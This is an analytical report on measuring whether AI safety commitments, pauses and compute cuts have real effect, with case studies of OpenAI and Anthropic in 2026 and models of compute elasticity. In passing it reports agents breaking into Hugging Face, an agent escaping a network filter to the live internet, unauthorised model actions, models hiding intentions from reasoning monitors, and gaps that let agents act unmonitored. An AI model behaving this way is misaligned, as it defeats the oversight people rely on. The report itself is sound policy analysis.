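# Verifying the Real Effect of AI Safety Measures and Compute Reductions

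## What a commitment promises and what it delivers

AI safety commitments are promises by companies and governments to limit the harm that artificial intelligence may do. Some concern safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a cyberattack. Others concern speed, such as a promise to delay training the next model or to put less computing power into research that makes models more capable. A company can do exactly what it promised and still change very little, if the filter misses the requests that matter or the research continues under a different label. The actual change has to be measured, and much of the difficulty is in defining what to measure.

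### Compute, training and safeguards

Compute is the computing power used for AI, which engineers measure in chip-hours or arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training creates a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text and images and adjusting billions of internal settings, as ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) explains. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, whether for customers or inside the company. Capabilities R&D is the research, experimentation and training that makes AI systems more capable. It also uses inference, since researchers constantly test their models and use them to write code. A company can often move the same chips between these uses.

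Governments are interested in compute because it is physical. According to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the most advanced models need a great deal of compute, and the amount used to train them has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. The brief also points out that large data centres are hard to hide, that chips can't be copied the way data or algorithms can, and that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A promise about compute therefore contains a number that an outsider has some hope of checking.

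A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent harm from a deployed model. Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) lists two that OpenAI uses against hackers: training the model to refuse requests that would enable clear abuse, and monitoring across the whole system. Companies also ban users who misuse their models, and now apply some of the same controls to models still in training.

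At first, companies promised to slow down only if their safeguards fell short. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 is also conditional. It requires safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release, if a model reaches the "Critical" level of some dangerous capability. OpenAI applied that rule in August 2026, when it slowed work on its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

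By then some in the industry wanted to slow development itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, gave two reasons. The first was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a test. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could do catastrophic damage, and wanted safety work to have time to catch up. This approach is called pacing, which Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines as intervening to delay when AI of a given capability arrives. Lifland also argues that the two kinds of promise depend on each other. A rule that demands safeguards needs a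 restriction to fall back on when a company has not met it, such as a stop on large training runs, and somebody then has to check that the runs have stopped.

### Effective yield

The nominal measure is the promise as written, such as a 15% cap on research compute or a filter on all traffic. Its effective yield (not a standard term) is its actual effect divided by its promised effect, both relative to a baseline of what would have happened without the measure. The closest established quantity is the "realisation rate" of energy-saving programmes. *Savings Definitions and EM&V Components*, a glossary from the US government laboratory NREL, defines this as the savings an independent evaluator finds divided by the savings the programme claimed.

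Verifying that a commitment had its promised effect means answering four questions that people often conflate in public discussion. Did the company adopt the measure? Did it apply the measure everywhere it was meant to? Did the measure work where the company applied it? Did something elsewhere undo the effect?

OpenAI's monitoring of its own models shows that a company can adopt a safety measure without applying it to all its work. If its August 2026 announcement is accurate, OpenAI has expanded the monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the requirement applies to reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success) and to evaluations, where these involve tools and the model is at least as capable as one called Sol. OpenAI later extended it to all inference with Astra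 that involves tools, but work without tools is not covered. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, which gives OpenAI a reason to keep coverage narrow.

It is even less certain whether the monitoring works. OpenAI officials acknowledged open questions about one of its main parts, reading the model's written reasoning, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* in Business Standard. ARY News mentions 2025 research by OpenAI which found that a model can learn to hide its intentions in its reasoning if it knows it is being monitored. This is a case of displacement, the part of a measure's effect that is lost because the restricted activity moves elsewhere or takes another form.

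Shortfalls in a safety measure's coverage and effectiveness compound. A hypothetical company says its filter will stop all of the 1,000 harmful requests that would otherwise succeed each month. It runs the filter on 90% of the relevant traffic, so the filter checks 900 of those requests. It catches 80% of them, or 720. A quarter of the people it stops then get what they wanted by some other route, which accounts for 180 requests, so the filter prevents 540 of the promised 1,000.

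effective yield = adoption × coverage × efficacy × (1 − displacement) = 1 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.54

None of these rates looks alarming by itself, but together they reduce the promised effect by nearly half. Adoption is 1 here because the filter ran all month. If the company had switched it on halfway through the month and requests had arrived evenly, the yield would have been 27%.

The multiplication holds only if each rate applies to what the previous step left over, and only if the rates count harmful requests rather than all traffic. Coverage is usually the rate that gets this wrong. If the 10% of traffic without a filter carried half of the harmful requests, the relevant coverage would be 50%, even if the company truthfully reported 90%, and the yield would fall to 30%. The same arithmetic shows roughly which improvements would help most. Perfect coverage would raise the original 54%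 yield to 60%, a filter that missed nothing would raise it to 67.5%, and ending displacement would raise it to 72%. These gains assume that the factors stay independent, which they may not, because a better filter probably sends more people elsewhere.

The yield can be above 100% or below zero. A company's delay may have a larger effect than promised if it persuades a rival to delay too, or a negative effect if it only gives the lead to a less careful developer.

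### The baseline

The baseline is the hardest term in the definition to determine, because nobody observes it. People who evaluate energy-saving programmes have faced this problem for decades. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidebook for Energy Efficiency Evaluation, Measurement, and Verification* (2019) defines savings as the difference between the energy people use with a measure in place and the energy they would otherwise have used, and calls determining the second figure a "key challenge". A factory that installs efficient equipment might otherwise have kept its old machines, bought new but less efficient ones, or bought the same efficient equipment a few years later. The saving depends on which of these the factory would have done, even though its meter reading after the installation is the same in each case.

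The same thing happens with compute. Suppose a company devotes 100 units of compute to capabilities R&D and promises to cut this to 80 within a year. At the end of the year, an auditor confirms the cut to 80.

| What the company would have used without the promise | Actual effect | Effective yield, against a promised cut of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units (no change) | 20 | 100% |
| 85 units (it was moving chips to customers anyway) | 5 | 25% |
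| 150 units (it was expanding) | 70 | 350% |

Every row is consistent with the audited figure, so a more accurate audit would not help us choose between them. All the uncertainty is in the left-hand column. The last row also shows a weakness in the promise itself, which used the present level as its baseline even though the industry is growing quickly.

Energy evaluators can estimate what would have happened without a programme by comparing participants with similar households or firms outside it. This seldom works for AI. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and they watch each other closely, so a company that made no promise is a poor guide to what its rival would have done. Past trends are not much better. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an autumn 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models,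 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On that estimate, a baseline drawn from the previous year's pace would have been too low by a factor of about two. To measure the effect of the six-week delay described in the article, one would also need to know when the training run would otherwise have begun. If the chips or the data had not been ready until December, some of those weeks would have passed anyway.

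The company's own plans are the best evidence available, but the company also has the most to gain from a high baseline.

Commitments are also subject to a selection effect. EPA notes that the customers most likely to claim a rebate for efficient equipment are those who would have bought it anyway, whom evaluators call free riders. We should likewise expect AI companies to promise most readily what burdens them least, which may be something they already planned to do. Effective yield is stricter on this point than the realisation rate, which uses gross savings and so, as NREL defines them, counts savings regardless of why people took part. Effective yield is closer to what evaluators call net savings, the savings that the programme caused.

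One method from the energy literature carries over well. When a programme replaces old equipment early, EPA recommends a dual baseline, in which evaluators compare the new equipment with the old until the date the owner would have replaced it anyway, and with ordinary new equipment after that. Many AI safeguards are likewise adopted earlier than they would have been anyway. If customers would have forced a company to adopt a misuse filter within a year, a promise to adopt it now deserves credit for one year of filtering.

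### Compliance and effect

Research on verification has mostly concerned compliance, which is the easier problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outsider could check compliance with rules on AI work that occupies thousands of chips for months, using several independent layers of evidence from hardware and staff. The scheme starts with declarations, in which a company reports what chips it has and what it ran on them. A declaration has to be correct, meaning that the declared work is what really ran, and complete, meaning that the company ran nothing it did not declare.

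A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete, and the two failures need different checks. A company that trains a new model and reports the work as customer inference has made an incorrect declaration. If it trains the model in a data centre it never listed, the declaration is incomplete, even though every line may be accurate. Someone hiding a violation would choose whichever check was weakest, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that the weakest check catches it, as Baker and colleagues observe. Lifland makes the same distinction in his proposal for verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), in which companies regularly report how they divide compute among uses and an outside auditor checks the reports. The auditor must confirm the reported division for the compute they can see, and then confirm that there is no other compute.

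Even if a declaration passes on both counts and the declared work obeys every rule, the rules may not do any good. Baker and colleagues point out that one can verify that a developer trained a model with fewer than some number of operations, or that the model scored below some mark on a risk test, and still need a separate analysis to find out whether the rule addresses the concern behind it. They call the design of good rules an unsolved problem and leave it outside their scope. For example, as algorithms become more efficient, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a company can fully comply with a fixed limit on operations year after year while the limit does less and less to restrain what its models can do.

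Energy evaluators distinguish verification from evaluation. In NREL's usage, verification confirms that a programme was carried out as designed, while evaluation determines what effect it had. Verification would therefore check adoption, coverage and any displacement onto chips that the company failed to declare. Evaluation is needed to assess efficacy and displacement to another company, which the first company's declarations would not reveal.

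Amodei wants companies to spend the time they gain from a delay now on making models safer, and thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of later ones. By that standard, a company could postpone a training run for as long as it promised, slow the arrival of new capabilities by the same amount, and still achieve nothing if safety work did not advance in the meantime. A promised effect therefore has to be stated as a specific outcome, such as weeks of delay or reduction of risk, because the same measure may have a yield near 100% on one and near zero on the other.

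### Two hard cases

Suppose a company has 100,000 research chips, of which 10,000 are idle in a typical month. It promises a 10% cut and switches off the idle chips. An auditor could easily confirm the cut. But if the chips were idle because the researchers had no work for them, the company is free riding, since its research continues exactly as before and the yield is zero.

The answer changes if the chips were idle because a tenth of them are always broken or waiting for repair. The remaining 90,000 will break down at the same rate, so before long only 81,000 will be working where 90,000 worked before. The cut will then be a real 10%, unless the company quietly repairs the chips it switched off and swaps them in. A cut that has no effect when the company announces it in January may also have one by March, if the idle chips would have had work by then. An auditor who finds idle chips has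 to find out why they are idle and how long they would have stayed idle.

The other case is a filter that blocks requests nobody makes. Suppose it catches 99% of testers' requests for help with some rare weapon, then runs for a year without blocking anything. If the company promised to stop 99% of such requests and there were none, the yield is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, and reporting it as either 100% or zero would be a mistake. The test result is still some evidence of what the filter would do if a request came.

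A filter's log could be empty for any of three reasons. Nobody may have wanted the information. Some people may have wanted it but known about the filter and not tried, in which case the filter prevented harm, except where those people went to another model. Or people may have asked in words the filter failed to recognise, and got their answers. To tell these apart, an investigator would need other evidence, such as traffic from before the company installed the filter, or results from an independent method of searching the conversations it let through.

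## Whether companies have kept their promises

Researchers who check whether AI companies keep their promises mostly work from what the companies publish. This is often enough to establish that a company adopted a measure, but seldom much more. There is even less public evidence about promises on compute, so outsiders have had to rely on leaks, company announcements and, in Anthropic's case, the prospectus it filed before listing its shares in November 2026.

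### The White House commitments

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to publish what their models can and cannot do, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are a model's internal settings, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model. The White House created no mechanism to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

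In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 indicators, each quoted verbatim from the eight commitments. A company got one point for each indicator it could be shown to meet. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The team used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports, so each company had some control over its own score.

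The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the early signers' business better. If so, the companies that promised first had the least to change, which is another instance of the free-rider problem.

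Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, which can't be right, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, so the average is at most 21%.) Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. This is odd, because these rewards attract reports only if people know about them.

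The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them. But half of the companies made no models of that kind and automatically received a full score. The other eight averaged 84%.

### What a score can show

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise. A company could score zero on a promise it kept, since only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. For example, a company may guard its model weights well but say little about how, because the details would help a thief.

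A company's silence is still some evidence that it broke a promise, and that evidence is stronger when a company that kept the promise would be likely to say so. Suppose half of a group of companies keep a promise, and those that break it never publish proof of keeping it. If 80% of the companies that keep it publish proof, a silent company has a 17% chance of having kept it. If only 30% publish, the chance is 41%. A score of zero for a public reward scheme should therefore count against a company more than a zero for a confidential security programme. Even in security, at least one company met each indicator, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

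A point can also mislead. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues say they credited constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them. They had little choice, because the White House text never defined what would count as protecting children. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which the researchers attribute to market forces. A company that sells a model will describe what it can do even without a promise to the White House.

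The 53% average therefore mostly measures publicly visible adoption and has no baseline, so it is far from a measure of effective yield. It would help if companies followed one of the study's recommendations and published a report six months after making a commitment, saying what they did about it and whether they would have done the same without it.

### Whether the safeguards are enough

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgement. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using public documents up to 3 June 2026 and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral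 failed. No company got more than a D+ in "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity.

The experts graded against absolute standards, so being better than the competition was not enough for a good mark. In risk assessment, they considered tests that companies had carried out and disregarded stated intentions. But each expert chose how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so it is hard to tell how much proof a company needed for a B. The five companies that answered the survey also took the first five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, or their answers may have given the experts more to credit. Taking part in the survey is also one of the indicators.

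A narrower study from December 2025 looked only at the companies' safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The researchers gave credit to companies that offered proof in advance that their planned safeguards would be sufficient, or arranged for outsiders to verify this. However, few frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, which makes it hard to say what would count as sufficient.

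Both exercises require more than a statement that safeguards exist. But a framework is a plan, so a high score would not show that the company follows it or that the safeguards work against people trying to get around them.

The frameworks also let the companies decide which safeguards are enough. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a dangerous model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the group, and complains that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes. As long as OpenAI's executives decide what "sufficiently" means, outsiders will rarely be able to show that they broke this promise.

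### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) for systems much more intelligent than humans. It said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. A few days later Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its share of compute had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

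That is fairly strong evidence that the team did not get what most people thought OpenAI had promised it. But Kahn's sources were anonymous and the evidence is testimony rather than records. Even complete records would leave open what the promise was. "Secured to date" fixed the total at its 2023 level, while the company went on buying chips, and "over the next four years" did not fix a rate. The difference is large. Take a hypothetical company that has 100 units of compute in the first year and doubles its total every year, so that it has 1,500 unit-years to spend over the four years:

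| What "20%" could mean | Compute for alignment over four years | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything, including new chips | 300 unit-years | 20% |
| A fifth of the original chips, in each of the four years | 80 unit-years | 5.3% |
| A fifth of one year's use of the original chips, spread over four years | 20 unit-years | 1.3% |

Only the second and third rows fit the promise's wording, although a casual reader would take the top row's meaning from the headline. An auditor would have to decide which reading applies before counting any chips. The four years run until July 2027, so strictly speaking the deadline has not passed, but the team that was meant to use the compute has been gone since 2024.

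### Weaker promises and unpromised pauses

Companies can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if they approached a dangerous threshold. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Anthropic made its change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models.

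Anyone who scores a company against its current policy will miss such changes, because the company may fully comply with a policy that now requires less. It would be better to keep the original wording as the nominal measure and record the date and content of every revision. Some revisions may be justified, for example when a company drops a rule that turned out not to reduce risk.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, on the condition that several well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stop at the same time on terms everybody could verify. The institute notes that this condition made either unlikely. The companies did not specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide that it was over.

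Both companies then paused some training anyway, without waiting for others. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer but continued smaller-scale training and evaluations. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents that included unauthorised actions by its Mythos 5 model in a British government test. Anthropic disclosed its pause after the fact, around the start of September.

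By late summer the companies were promising less than before, but at least by their own accounts they had done more than those promises required. A scorecard that compares promises with actions cannot record this well. But nobody can plan around such pauses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that the companies' decisions so far had been ad hoc. He also thought they had not used the time to put serious preventative controls in place.

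### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the company's network filtering and reached the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reported. Before resuming, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do further red-teaming. It also decided never to resume training the model involved.

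This commitment was precise by industry standards, with a stated scope and end. OpenAI says it met both conditions. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it repaired these weaknesses and found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Finding embarrassing faults makes the exercise more credible, but OpenAI wanted to resume training and also decided when the testing was sufficient.

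OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in effect. The day before the announcement, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They found the weaknesses in a separate review earlier in the year, so their report neither shows that the September repairs failed nor independently supports OpenAI's claim that they worked.

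The length of the pause is also uncertain. OpenAI says it lasted 11 days, and counting back from 1 October gives a start date of 20 September, the day of the incident. The company stopped the affected run that day but decided to pause everything else "subsequently", so most of the work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

How much this delayed OpenAI's next model is a separate question, since the pause was meant to fix a security problem and the company never promised any particular delay. OpenAI said in August that the tighter controls after the Hugging Face break-in had come at great cost and delayed frontier research, but it gave no figure.

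### Anthropic moves its start date

Anthropic's delay was different because it was partly meant to slow development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to the passages quoted in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, the company wanted time to protect its weights from theft and to improve alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the extra time "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress in January.

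Critics quickly asked how anyone outside Anthropic could verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The dates are also vague, since "November" to "January" could mean anything from about one month to three, and Anthropic's statement is the only evidence that the delay is six weeks or more.

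On 26 October Anthropic filed its S-1, the prospectus that American companies publish before selling shares to the public. In it Anthropic said that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to harden its protection against theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something.

The filing date makes the evidence a little stronger than the critics allow. Anthropic put the delay on record before November began, so it cannot have missed its start date and then come up with a reason. It may still have known in October that the chips or data would not be ready. The legal risk is mostly a reason to believe that Anthropic chose to delay by more than a month. It is a weaker reason to believe the company's stated motives, which would be much harder to prove false in court. The statement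 also appears in the section on business risks, where companies tend to list every danger they can think of because investors are more likely to sue over an omitted risk than an exaggerated one. I still consider the prospectus better evidence than the essay, but it doesn't show how much research continued during the delay.

### What went on during the delay

Anthropic says it continued small-scale internal research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese account of the essay. The delay therefore applies to one large training run and leaves much of capabilities R&D unaffected. Researchers can use the extra weeks for small experiments that improve the plan for the large run, so a better model may make up for some of the lost time.

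Anthropic's staffing gives a better idea of what it gave up. In the preceding months it had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and it was moving more than 100 others. While engineers are securing model weights, for example, they are not making the next model more capable. These figures also come from Anthropic, but a false claim about the jobs of more than 100 people would be hard to keep up because they would all know.

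Tech Trenches objects that the products kept arriving on schedule, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But Anthropic must have pretrained those models earlier, so their release dates are weak evidence about a run planned for November. Tech Trenches also contrasts the six weeks with the four months, from February to June, for which Anthropic held back Mythos. But a late release mainly affects customers, and the company can keep using the model in its own research, whereas a late training run postpones the model for everyone, including Anthropic.

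### The 14-day wait

In the same essay, Amodei announced a trial rule under which Anthropic, for 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. It may use the model for security and safety research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. Amodei sees the rule as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

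Researchers can keep using the previous model during the 14-day wait, so their work slows down but does not stop. Suppose the new model would let them work 20% faster. In two weeks with the old model, they would do what would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, so the rule would delay them by 2.3 days. If Anthropic would have spent the first week testing the model anyway, the delay would be about half that. With the same 20% speedup, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by 10 to 15 days.

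The delay to research grows with the new model's contribution to it. If the model doubled the researchers' speed, the 14-day wait would delay their work by a full week, and if research depended on the model entirely, by nearly all of the 14 days. This counts in favour of Amodei's idea, because the rule would slow progress most when AI was speeding it up most. The wait is also meant to give human researchers time to study the new model, and the whole 14 days may be useful for that even if the delay to capabilities is small.

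It will be harder to establish whether Anthropic keeps the rule than whether it moved a training run. The company decides which work counts as safety research, and some work is both safety and capabilities research. For example, a better method for catching a model that cheats in training makes the model safer and probably more useful. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei did not say that anyone would check the 14 days or record which jobs used the new model. An outsider would need such a record, the date training ended, and enough knowledge of the projects to judge their purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's, but the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has yet given them all the access it promised.

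## How much a cut in compute slows AI progress

Companies state promised compute cuts as a number of chips or a percentage, but the purpose of a cut is to gain time. Working out how much time a cut would gain requires an estimate of how strongly the pace of AI progress depends on compute. No leading company has publicly reported what happened to its research after a deep cut, so the estimates come from surveys, economic models and the history of AI research. The estimates are similar for small cuts but differ several-fold for large ones.

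### The response curve

The simplest model is a power law:

speed of progress = (remaining share of research compute)^a

A speed of 1 is the pace without the cut. The exponent a is an elasticity, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) defines as the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1% and the others stay the same. If a were 1, halving the compute would halve the speed, and if a were 0, cutting compute would not change the speed. If a is between 0 and 1, progress slows by a smaller percentage than compute falls, as one would expect if researchers drop their least promising experiments first and run others on a smaller scale.

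Anyone who guesses how much a given cut would slow progress has implicitly chosen an exponent. During a debate about export controls on chips, one forecaster guessed that a fivefold cut in compute, with the same researchers, would make algorithmic progress about half as fast. (Algorithmic progress means better methods, which let a company reach the same capability with less compute.) The exponent is then log 2 / log 5, or 0.43. Other guesses convert in the same way:

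| What slows down | Cut in compute | Slowdown | Implied a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, with human researchers | 5-fold | 2-fold | 0.43 |
| Algorithmic progress, with human researchers | 10-fold | 2.5-fold | 0.40 |
| Algorithmic progress, with fully automated research | 5-fold | 3.5-fold | 0.78 |
| All AI progress, once AI is rapidly improving AI | 10-fold | 5-fold | 0.70 |

The first two rows don't independently confirm each other, because both rely on work by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. The second comes from the group's AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI development, and is based on interviews and surveys of researchers. The first draws on survey answers the group had collected earlier. The researchers were also mostly estimating how much they would gain from more compute, which may differ from how much they would lose with less.

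The exponent is higher for automated research because the chips run the AI researchers as well as the experiments. The forecaster behind the third row gave experiments an exponent of 0.5 and added 0.25 for the AI workforce. The workforce exponent is smaller because a cut mainly reduces the number of workers, and having ten times as many workers achieves less than making them ten times as fast. The combined exponent of 0.75 gives a 3.3-fold slowdown, which the forecaster rounded up to 3.5.

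Companies are now somewhere between the human and automated cases. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thinks that AI doing AI research probably explains most of the recent doubling of Anthropic's pace, although the speedup could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. The exponent for a cut today is therefore probably above 0.43 and rising.

A fixed exponent also leaves out feedback. If a cut delays the next model, researchers work with a weaker assistant in the meantime, which delays the model after that. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this loop could keep accelerating by itself if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the productivity gain per point at 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been increasing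 lately. They ask companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and inference, which would narrow the range considerably.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

The power law assumes that researchers can always make up for missing compute to the same degree, however little is left. Economists often use a more general formula with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

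speed = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is compute and L is research labour, human or artificial, both relative to their present level. The weight α sets how much compute matters at the start, and ρ sets how well compute and labour can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, so a company with few chips can compensate with more research labour. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits progress. If σ equals 1, the formula becomes the power law, with a equal to α.

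The next table is a hypothetical calculation of the slowdown when labour stays constant and both inputs start with equal weight.

| Research compute left | Slowdown if σ = 2.58 | Slowdown if σ = 1 | Slowdown if σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.05-fold | 1.05-fold | 1.05-fold |
| 20% | 1.8-fold | 2.2-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 10% | 2.2-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.2-fold |
| 5% | 2.4-fold | 4.5-fold | 7.0-fold |

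A 10% cut has almost the same effect in all three columns, so a company would learn very little from one about which column applies to it, and would have to cut deeply to find out.

Sceptics of runaway AI progress took the figure of 0.7 from an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing and applied it to AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that, if the figure holds and compute is fixed, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast as today. Economic estimates of the substitution parameter ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts this ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's speed.

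Forethought, a research organisation, considers the lower ceilings implausible. The manufacturing data typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, which is a weak basis for predicting the effects of changes of a thousandfold or more. AI researchers can also often test ideas on small models, whereas a washing-machine factory can't test its ideas on tiny washing machines. Better algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. In the calculation above, a tenfold cut would then slow progress by a factor of 3.2 to 3.6.

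Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using 2014–2024 data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They looked at how the companies' mix of compute and staff changed with the relative prices of the two. They got opposite results from two versions of the model.

In the first version, research needs compute of any kind. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and companies bought so much more of it that the share of research budgets going to staff did not grow. That share would have grown if compute and labour were complements, because companies would have kept them in fairly steady proportion. The two therefore looked like substitutes, with σ estimated at 2.58. In the second version, research needs experiments close in size to the largest models. Those experiments became more expensive as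 models grew, and companies paid for them anyway, which made compute and labour look like near-perfect complements. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is an impossible value but within statistical error of zero. If σ were zero, a tenfold cut in compute would slow progress tenfold.

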